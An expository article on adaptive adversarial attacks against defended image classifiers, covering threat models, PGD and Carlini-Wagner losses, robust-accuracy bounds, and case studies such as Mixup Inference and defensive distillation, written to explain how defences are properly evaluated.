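# Adaptive attacks on defended models and the loss functions behind them

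## What does an attack on a defended model measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The textbook example is a photograph that a network classifies correctly until every pixel is shifted by an amount too small to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers. In an extreme case, they made a large network, Inception v3, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

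Researchers responded with defences that train the model differently, clean the input before it reaches the model, or add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The defended model is the model together with everything added to protect it. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Usually the designer keeps a standard search procedure and changes the attack loss, which is the quantity the search is meant to maximise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that few defences had withstood such attacks and that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong.

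The accuracy a paper reports under attack is easy to misread because it depends on the attack as much as on the model. A defended model with a reported accuracy of 75% under attack may be robust on 75% of inputs or on none.

### Inputs, budgets and norms

An image classifier computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z(x) for an input x, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit:

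f(x) = argmax z(x).

If x is an input whose correct class is y, an adversarial example is an input x′ close to x for which f(x′) ≠ y. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen by the attacker, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success.

"Close" needs a number, and the threat model supplies it. A threat model states what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. For images it normally contains a perturbation budget ε, the largest change it allows, in one of three measures of distance:

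- L0 counts how many pixels differ.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three, remark that none of them is a perfect measure of what people perceive as similar.

The most common test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 numbers, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats ε = 8/255 as the standard budget for it, under the L∞ norm. The attacker may then move every one of the 3,072 values up or down by at most 8 levels. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. (Some papers write this budget as ε = 8, because they leave pixel values on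 the 0–255 scale.)

The same numerical budget allows different perturbations in different norms. If an attacker uses the whole L∞ budget of 8/255 on each of the 3072 input values, the L2 distance is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for its L2 ranking. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless without both the norm and the budget.

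### Searching inside a fixed budget

The attacker needs a loss that is large when the model is wrong. The usual starting point is cross-entropy, the quantity that classifiers commonly minimise in training. The softmax function first turns logits into probabilities,

p_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)) / (sum over all classes j of exp(z_j(x))),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class:

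L(x, y) = −log p_y(x).

The cross-entropy loss is 0.105 when the model assigns probability 0.9 to the right class, and 2.30 when it assigns probability 0.1. Cross-entropy has flaws as an attack loss, some of them serious against defended models, but it is enough to show how the search works.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established as the reference attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker increases the loss, but the method is called "descent" because they describe it as descent on the negative loss.

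1. Choose a random starting point x₀ within the budget around the original x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image this is 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, and move each colour value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project. Any value that has gone more than ε from its original goes back to the limit, and any value that has left the valid pixel range goes back to the end of that range.
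5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then check whether the model misclassifies the result.

In one line, for the L∞ norm:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

The sign comes from how the loss changes for a small step δ, which is roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ. If no entry of δ may exceed α in size, that sum is largest when each entry has size α and the same sign as its gradient entry. If the limit is on the L2 norm of δ instead, the sum is largest when δ points along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length.

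With ε = 8 and α = 2, both in pixel levels, a random start might move a colour value from 100 to 105. If the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Step size and step count matter because an attack with too few steps, or steps that are too small, cannot reach the edge of its budget. In some tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 each, a total of 2.5ε, so that the search could reach the boundary from any starting point.

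### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes the budget and makes the loss as high as it can. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that succeeds. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write this form as a maximisation:

maximise L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖.

The second term penalises distance from x, and λ sets its weight. If λ is too high, the search stays near x and fails, and if it is too low, the search succeeds but ends further away than necessary. The attacker therefore runs a binary search over λ and keeps the closest x′ that the model gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner's original version minimises distance plus a constant c times a loss, so λ corresponds to 1/c. They ran 20 rounds of binary search over c, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each.

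Their preferred loss is computed from the logits. The untargeted version is the margin loss, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right class, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. They also capped it, so that once the model misclassifies the input, making the error more confident no longer improves the loss and the search can focus on shrinking the change to the input.

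The two forms are related because every correctly classified image has a smallest distance at which a mistake becomes possible. If that distance is 5/255, an attack can succeed with a budget of 8/255 but not with 4/255. PGD tests one budget at a time, while a table of each image's smallest distance would show which images can be misclassified at every budget in that norm.

### Robust accuracy, with and without a detector

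Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the defended model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Leaving an input unchanged is always permitted, so an input that the model already misclassifies counts as not robust. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed accuracy on unaltered inputs, usually called clean accuracy.

Clean and robust accuracy can differ by more than 90 percentage points. RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from the same leaderboard, with listed robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%.

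A defended model that can reject inputs needs a different way of counting errors, because it can accept an input and classify it correctly, accept it and misclassify it, or reject it. As *GAT* (2019) points out, error is then no longer the complement of accuracy. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) applies different rules to altered and unaltered inputs. The model must accept an unaltered input and classify it correctly, but it may either reject an altered input within the budget or classify it correctly. An attack succeeds only if the model accepts the altered input and misclassifies it.

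Without the condition on unaltered inputs, a model that rejected everything would have a perfect score. The same problem arises to a lesser degree whenever two detectors reject different shares of unaltered inputs, so evaluators fix the false-positive rate, which is the share of unaltered inputs that a detector wrongly rejects. Suppose a detector rejects 50 of 1,000 unaltered images, a rate of 5%, and the model classifies 880 of the remaining 950 correctly. If an attack then finds misclassified versions of 500 of those 880 images that the detector accepts, at most 380 images remain, and robust accuracy at that false-positive rate is at most 38%.

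A fixed false-positive rate makes detectors comparable but doesn't ensure that the attack is strong. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested a detector that rejects images to which a generative model of CIFAR-10 assigns low likelihood. They set the threshold to reject 1% of natural images. The detector caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made by PGD when the attack ignored the detector. When they added the likelihood to the attack's objective and ran PGD again, the detector caught 0% at the same threshold.

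### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

Suppose an attack produces x′ from x, and the evaluator confirms that x′ is within the budget and that the defended model gets it wrong. This proves that x is not robust, regardless of how the attacker found x′. A failed attack proves much less, because there may be no adversarial example near x, or the search may have missed one.

Now let R be the set of test inputs that are truly robust and S the set that survive the attack. No verified adversarial example can exist for a member of R, so every member of R is also in S. Hence

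robust accuracy = |R| / n ≤ |S| / n,

where n counts all the test inputs. The survivors' share can overstate robust accuracy and can never understate it. Distances behave the same way. The smallest successful change that an attack finds is one of the successful changes that exist, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them all.

Some methods can prove, for particular inputs, that no permitted change causes an error. The share of inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

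Take 1,000 test images, of which the defended model classifies 900 correctly. Attack A fools it on 400 of those 900 and attack B on 350, and 250 images fall to both. The number that fall to at least one attack is 400 + 350 − 250 = 500, which leaves 400. Robust accuracy is at most 40%. Attack A alone would have given a limit of 50%, attack B alone 55%. If a proof covers 250 images, robust accuracy lies between 25% and 40%, and the other 150 survivors are simply undecided. (A proof and a verified adversarial example for the same image would contradict each other, and the evaluator would have to look for a bug.)

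The arithmetic depends on combining attacks image by image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Combining them can change the result substantially. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tests MID, a method for protecting the privacy of training data, against the four attacks in AutoAttack, a widely used fixed set. The test used 1,024 face images and a budget of 0.031. Run separately, the attacks left the model with 0.9%, 0.9%, 16.9% and 88.8% accuracy. Counted together, they left it with 0%, because every image the model classified correctly under one attack was misclassified under another.

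Carlini and Wagner had already said that proofs give a lower bound on robustness and attacks give an upper bound, which is of little use when the attacks are weak. Uesato and colleagues formalized this by defining adversarial risk as the average, over inputs, of the highest loss anywhere within the budget. Researchers usually can't compute this maximum, so they report the loss at the point their attack found. That loss is never higher than the maximum, so the measured risk is biased downwards. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find.

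They then measured the gap for published defences by repeating the earlier kind of evaluation before running stronger attacks of their own.

| Defence | Test setting (L∞) | Accuracy, earlier kind of attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves an input towards images of high likelihood | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
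| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| A denoising network in front of the classifier | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |

Both columns give valid upper limits, but the left-hand ones are very loose except in the last row. The model in that row was adversarially trained, which means it learned from adversarial examples generated as training went on. PGD failed and a second, gradient-free attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

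That is decent evidence that the limit for adversarial training is close to the true value. Mądry and colleagues found more when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the losses it reached were tightly concentrated. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they grant that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. The limit still fell as attacks improved. Their CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. RobustBench later recorded 44.04% under AutoAttack for the model it lists from their paper.

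### When the limit fails

Everything above rests on the word "verified", and there are several ways to get the verification wrong.

The simplest way for an attack to be invalid is to produce an example outside the budget. Many papers write 8/255 as 0.031, which is really about 7.9/255, and RobustBench flags the entries that do so. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so an attack that succeeds at 0.031 also counts at 8/255, but one that succeeds at 8/255 may not count at 0.031. If pixel values must be whole numbers, a budget of 0.031 allows a change of at most 7 levels, since 8 would exceed it. Carlini and Wagner's changes were so small that rounding could undo them, so they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding to a valid image.

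The definition of robust accuracy assumes that the right answer stays the same everywhere within the attack budget. This is false for very large budgets. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. The assumption may also be false for some images at the usual budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and finds that people also misread many of the altered images that this model got wrong. The bound still holds for robust accuracy as defined, but some of the failures included in it are not clearly the model's mistakes.

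Next, the evaluator may measure success on a stand-in. An attacker can construct x′ on another model, such as the classifier without its defence or a smoothed copy of it, as long as the final check runs on the real defended model. The limit is then valid, though it may be too loose to be useful. Mądry and colleagues' defended network kept 86.0% accuracy on examples built on an ordinarily trained copy, against 45.8% when PGD was run on the defended network itself. If the evaluator instead counts successes on the stand-in, the figure can be too high or too low, so it does not bound the defended model's accuracy. The same problem arises if the final check leaves out a detector, or if the designers changed the defence after the attack.

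A subtler error can occur when a defence makes random choices. Suppose a defence resizes each image at random, and a particular x′ fools it on 10% of draws. An attacker who submits x′ 100 times will see at least one mistake with probability above 99.99%. Scoring x′ as broken because of that mistake treats a 10% failure rate as 100%. An evaluation can avoid this by fixing x′ first, running the defence on it again with fresh random draws, and reporting the average. Under some threat models, the attacker does get 100 tries and needs only one success. Clean accuracy must then be scored by the same rule, because the defence may also misclassify an unaltered image once in 100 draws.

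The limit is exact only for the images in the test, and extending it to images in general adds sampling error. If 40% of 1,000 random images survive the attack, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. With 100 images, it is about 10 points. The images also have to be a fair sample. Uesato and colleagues got a lower starting figure for random resizing than the original paper, partly because that paper tested only on images that every member of a fixed ensemble classified correctly. In the worked example, dividing the 400 survivors by the 900 correctly classified images instead of all 1,000 would give 44% rather than 40%.

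An attacker may tune the attack on the test images as much as they like, although this would be cheating in most of machine learning. Each success is checked on an individual image, so extra tuning can only bring the measured share of images that survive the attack closer to the true share.

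## Why assume that the attacker knows the defence?

An attack can give a valid upper limit on robust accuracy whether or not the attacker knows the defence, but knowing the defence can make that limit much tighter. For one defence described below, an attack that ignored it left 63% accuracy, while an attack built around it left 44%.

### Levels of knowledge

The usual way of grading attackers grew out of work on spam and malware filters. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted 2017) lists what an attacker might know: the training data, the features that the classifier computes from an input, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model, and the model's answers to the attacker's own test inputs. It then describes an attacker with perfect knowledge, including the trained model, and one with limited knowledge, who knows only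 the features and the type of algorithm and must collect data and train a substitute model to attack.

They tested both attackers on detectors that count keywords to identify malicious PDF files. The detectors wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might corrupt the file. An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker with limited knowledge trained the substitute on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector was trained on, and succeeded only slightly less often.

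Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study that defeated ten detectors, added an attacker who doesn't know that a defence exists. (They credit all three levels to Biggio and colleagues, whose paper has only two.)

| Knowledge of the defence | What the attacker has | How an evaluator tests it |
|---|---|---|
| None (oblivious) | The classifier without its defence | Attack the undefended classifier, then give the results to the defended model |
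| Partial | The type of defence and the training method, but not the parameters or exact training data | Train a substitute in the same way on other data, attack it, then try the results on the real defended model |
| Perfect | The defence and all its parameters | Attack the defended model directly, with a loss written for it |

An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so a defence that fails against one attacker in the table also fails against those who know more. Carlini and Wagner therefore consider the middle test interesting only when the oblivious attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded.

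The label "zero-knowledge" can mislead because papers use it differently. Carlini and Wagner's "zero-knowledge" attacker knows the classifier completely but is unaware of the detector. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), the term means an attacker who knows almost nothing about the system but can query it and adjust to the answers, and who could well be more dangerous. *When Not to Classify* (2017), which proposes a detector, avoids the confusion by stating what the attacker knows about both the classifier and the detector. In most of its experiments, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and none of the detector, and in one experiment the attacker has full knowledge of both.

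### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. This assumption is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published it in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply it to defences against adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret, even under a threat model in which the attacker cannot see the model itself.

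Several of the reasons carry over well. Research defences are public from the start, and Tramèr and colleagues could get source code for all thirteen they examined. An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge, as the PDF experiment showed with 100 files. A defence that is robust against an attacker who knows everything is also robust against any attacker who knows less and has the same budget, but the converse is false.

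Assuming a knowledgeable attacker also helps testers find rare failures, even when security isn't a concern. A system that fails on one random input in a billion will pass a million random tests more than 99.9% of the time. A deliberate search is more likely to expose the failure, so Carlini and colleagues recommend worst-case testing to people who have no particular attacker in mind. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a real attacker could run the same search.

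The analogy with cryptography is weaker for the key. An encryption key is a short random string that its owner can replace quickly, and a good cipher reveals none of it. The nearest equivalent in a defended model is the trained weights, but they are less suitable as a secret. Replacing them requires retraining the model, and an attacker who can query the model can build a working substitute. An adversarial example made for one network also often fools another network trained on different data, a property called transferability, so old attacks may still work after the weights have changed.

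Read strictly, Kerckhoffs's principle also can't justify white-box testing on its own. It assumes that the attacker knows the design but not the key, which is close to the partial-knowledge row of the table. A white-box attacker has the weights as well. The better justification is that weights are a poor key, and that robust accuracy is defined by the changes that exist within the budget, regardless of what anyone knows.

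### Two defences that held only against oblivious attacks

Mixup is a training method that fits a network to weighted averages of pairs of images, with the labels averaged in the same proportion. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, extended the idea to the moment of classification. Their defended model blends the input x with a randomly chosen clean image s,

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)s,

repeats this with other choices of s, and averages the network's outputs. With λ = 0.6, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255 in each blend. Pang and colleagues also expected the random background to disrupt whatever effect remained.

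They tested the defence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The strongest base model, a network adversarially trained on blended images, had 42.5% accuracy under PGD with 200 steps. With Mixup Inference added, it had 63.3% on adversarial examples made for the base model alone. (Tramèr and colleagues quote this as 63.4%.)

Other results in the same experiment suggest that this gain means little. Adding Gaussian noise to each input raised accuracy from 42.5% to 53.5%, and rotating each input at random raised it to 55.9%. An oblivious attacker fits the perturbation to a network that receives the perturbed image as is, so almost any further change to the image can look like a defence.

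Pang and colleagues did run an adaptive attack, which left about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues took the small difference from the oblivious result as a warning, because an attack designed around a defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it. The paper's appendix describes a sensible method, which averages the gradient over several blends at each step. The main text describes a different one, and the source code showed that this was the one they had used. It runs PGD several times on the same image and averages the finished perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ:

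x′ = x + (1/n)(δ₁ + … + δₙ).

Averaging the perturbations from several runs does not in itself produce a better attack than the individual runs, and if the runs disagree, much of the perturbation cancels. Suppose that six of ten runs raise a colour value by the full 8 levels and the other four lower it by 8. The average is a rise of 1.6 levels, a fifth of the budget. If the attacker instead averages ten gradients of equal size before each step, and six are positive and four negative, the average is positive and PGD takes a full step upwards. If the balance stays the same, the rise soon reaches the limit of 8 levels.

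Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack. At every step they drew new images to blend with, averaged the network's outputs as the defence does, and computed the gradient through the whole calculation:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(average of z(λxₜ + (1 − λ)sₖ) over k, y))).

With 50 steps of size 1/255, this left accuracy under attack at 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the base model. Mixup Inference had also lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points, from 89.7% to 84.2%. Tramèr and colleagues thought more steps or repetitions would probably reduce accuracy under attack further, but the blending made each attack require a lot of computation, and they stopped there.

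The second defence had no adaptive test. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) presents a defence against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. Over several rounds, the method expresses the image as a sum of cosine patterns, keeps the k strongest, and rebuilds the image from them. The rebuilt image then goes to a classifier trained on images compressed in the same way. The compression is meant to remove most of the attacker's changes.

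Bafna and colleagues tested their defence by making adversarial examples against the base classifier and showing that it classified most of them correctly after compression. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, they claimed over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed. Tramèr and colleagues found this improbable before running any tests, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a digit differently.

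Breaking the defence took little work. Every operation in the compression was already differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues treated the compression and the classifier as one function and ran the L0 attack from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper on it without other changes. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for a different, undefended network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it shows no sign that the defence gave any protection.

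### Adaptive tests become normal

Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The first two figures come from small samples. For 2017 they cite the study of ten detectors, and for 2018 they cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven.

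Researchers kept using the oblivious test partly because they could cite a respected paper by Carlini and Wagner. That paper had included the test only to show that some detectors failed even against an attacker who ignored them. In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that he and Wagner regretted not making this explicit, and asked others to stop citing the paper in support of such tests. Pang and colleagues cited it for that purpose later the same year.

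The spread of adaptive tests did not make the reported figures reliable. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and brought the accuracy of every one below its published figure. At least three of the thirteen papers, including Bafna and colleagues', had no explicit adaptive evaluation. The others had one that was too weak. (The sample was chosen to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences of the period failed.)

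A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers on attacks were partly to blame, since they usually presented the final successful attack and left out the failed attempts and the reasoning that led to it. The team broke all thirteen defences with known tools and with attacks simpler than those in the original defence papers, so lack of technique was not the obstacle.

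The people who run the first adaptive attack on a defence have also normally just spent months building it, so they have an obvious motive to want the attack to fail. Carlini and colleagues ask them to try as hard as they can to break their own work, which is good advice but difficult to enforce. A reader can therefore conclude very little about a defence from the fact that its paper contains an adaptive test.

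### Do real attackers know this much?

Many real attackers don't know the defence, and critics of this research have good examples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most defence papers study "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. They describe someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match who wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. This attacker can crop the picture or film a television screen. The viewers want the stream to work and will put up with visible changes, so the attacker has no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of the original.

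Most defence papers assume that the designer fixes the model and the attacker then studies it. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender has a large advantage, because any method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from that distribution and train a new model or a detector on them. Operators of deployed systems can sometimes respond in this way, but a white-box test doesn't measure how much that helps them.

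Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues brought together researchers from industry and universities for *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). They could not identify a real attacker who used gradients to craft an attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders cannot access the weights of such a system or easily query it, and its input features constrain one another. The paper considers simple blind changes to the traffic a more practical threat, and concludes that most defences against gradient attacks are a poor use of resources for these systems.

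I think this is a strong objection to using a white-box figure to predict what will happen to a deployed system, but a much weaker one to using white-box attacks to measure robustness. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, accepts that an attacker is unlikely to know the trained parameters, and uses the perfect-knowledge case as an upper bound on how much performance the system can lose. That bound is only reliable if the attack is strong. A poor white-box attack, like the first one on Mixup Inference, can miss failures that a less informed attacker would find.

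Denying an attacker gradients may also protect a model less than it seems to. Gradients help an evaluator find adversarial examples quickly, but a slower search may find the same ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection by assuming an attacker who runs much the same search as the paper's gradient-guided attack, but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. The paper has not observed such an attacker, though the PDF experiment does show that limited knowledge can be enough.

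Carlini and colleagues concede much of what Gilmer and colleagues say about the size of the permitted change. They describe L2 and L∞ budgets as highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They defend using these budgets because they are precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under a more realistic threat model too. The second reason applies only to negative results, since a model that withstands attacks at 8/255 may still miss the cropped boxing match.

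Being able to change a defence after deployment helps, but only if the attacker does not adapt to the change. Gilmer and colleagues note that when attacks are computed from the defender's current parameters, there is no fixed distribution of attacks to train against. An attacker who gets access to each new version can compute a new attack against it.

### What a claim based on secrecy has to show

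Carlini and colleagues still allow a designer to rely on keeping some information from the attacker, if that secret meets two conditions. The designer must be able to replace it efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition, since anyone who can work out the expected output can subtract it to recover the vector. New random choices for each input are acceptable, provided the designer assumes the attacker knows their distribution.

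Even a secret that meets both conditions may protect nothing. Mixup Inference draws new images for every classification, and Tramèr and colleagues evaluated their attack without knowing which ones it would draw. Knowing how the defence chose them was enough for the attack to succeed. The designer therefore has to test an attack that averages over the possible values of the secret, as well as one that tries to learn the value in use.

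The partial-knowledge test in the table is the natural way to check this. The evaluator builds a second copy of the defence from the public description, with a different secret, attacks the copy as strongly as possible, and checks the results on the original. If the threat model allows queries, the evaluator also needs to show how accuracy changes as the number of queries grows. The white-box accuracy should be reported alongside these results. If a defended model keeps 70% accuracy against an attacker without the secret and 10% against one who has it, 60 percentage points of the claimed accuracy depend on the attacker not learning the secret.

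If the designer instead claims that the operator will replace the defence after an attack, accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough evidence. The designer would need to show how quickly the operator notices an attack and installs a new version, how much damage an attacker can do in the meantime, and whether the old adversarial examples still work afterwards.

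## What makes a loss function suitable for attacking a defence?

An attacker who knows how a defence works still has to turn that knowledge into an attack loss, and a loss can be bad in two unrelated ways. It can be hard to maximise, so that gradient steps fail to increase it even though better points exist nearby. It can also be inconsistent, meaning that a higher value doesn't always give a stronger attack on the actual defence. A better search procedure sometimes helps when a loss is hard to maximise, but it can't fix an inconsistent loss because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, even a search that finds the exact maximum may return an input on which the attack fails.

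### Cross-entropy and extreme logits

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of cross-entropy as

∇L(x, y) = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + (sum over wrong classes i of p_i ∇z_i).

The gradient of each wrong class's logit is multiplied by that class's probability, and the gradient of the right class's logit by p_y − 1. When the model is almost certain of the right class, all these multipliers are close to zero.

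If a two-class model gives the right class a logit of 0 and the wrong class a logit of −200, the wrong class has a probability of about e^−200, or 10^−87. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10^−45, so the computer stores zero. The probability of the right class rounds to exactly 1, which makes p_y − 1 zero as well. Every entry of the gradient and of its sign is then zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point, and the final accuracy figure looks the same as a robust model's.

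The margin loss for the same logits is −200, and its gradient is ∇z_wrong − ∇z_right. The multipliers stay at 1 and −1 however large the gap between the logits becomes, so the search has a direction to follow.

Rounding starts to distort cross-entropy well before the right logit leads by 200. Once the lead reaches about 17, p_y rounds to 1 and the search stops pushing the right logit down, though it still pushes the wrong one up until the lead reaches about 100.

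A gradient that is tiny but not zero does not weaken PGD under the L∞ norm, because PGD keeps only the sign of each entry. It does weaken the attack if the code omits the sign, a mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found in the code for one detector. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the margin loss. Success rates with the two losses normally differ by a few percentage points at most. The size of the cross-entropy gradient can range from 10^−5 or less on a confident prediction to 1 on a close one, while the size of the margin loss gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. Without the sign, the cross-entropy attack took tiny steps on the images that the model classified most confidently.

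### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence, defensive distillation, that produces extreme logits as a side effect. It uses a softmax with a temperature T,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T)),

and has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A handwritten 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
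3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the second network learns logits about 100 times larger. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the large logits. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and got an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

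Defensive distillation looked very strong at first. In the original tests on MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also withstood the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the original attack, which changes a few pixels at a time, by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the softmax and its gradient. They also made two small changes to how it picks pixels. The modified attack changed 36.4 pixels on average and produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the earlier version. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never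 changes which one is largest, so the images that succeed also fool the defended model without the division.

The same modified attack succeeded on only 86% of images for an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison isn't quite fair, because they had tuned the attack on distilled networks. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that distillation helped.

An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong quantity, even when its gradients don't vanish. One version of the pixel attack used the logits directly and had gradients of ordinary size or larger, but it still failed on distilled networks. It chose pixels that would raise the target class's logit and lower the sum of all the others. If a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 but also raised the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack left that pixel alone, even if the unlikely class had a logit of −100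 and no chance of winning.

Dividing by T didn't rescue the fast gradient sign method either, and Carlini and Wagner say that they cannot explain why.

### The margin loss and a scale-free version

In their next paper, Carlini and Wagner compared seven attack losses on MNIST. The most effective was the margin loss. Its untargeted and targeted forms are

M(x, y) = (highest z_i among i ≠ y) − z_y,

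M_t(x) = z_t − (highest z_i among i ≠ t),

where t is the class the attacker wants. When they computed the targeted margin from probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded on only 44% to 74% of attempts with random target classes, depending on how it kept pixel values valid. Computed from logits, it succeeded every time. (They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven. In their table it also always succeeded, but with changes about 25% larger on average than the margin loss needed.)

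Even without rounding, losses computed from probabilities work poorly in a search for the smallest adversarial change, because no single weight on the loss suits the whole search. For one such loss, the average gradient was 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to get the search moving is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, and the search moves further from the original image than it needs to.

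In "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks", attacks using the margin loss succeeded on 100% of images for distilled networks under all three norms tested (L0, L2 and L∞). The average L2 change needed to reach a random target class was 1.76 for undistilled networks and 2.2 for distilled ones on MNIST, and 0.33 and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have made the attacker's changes somewhat larger, but it did not stop the attack.

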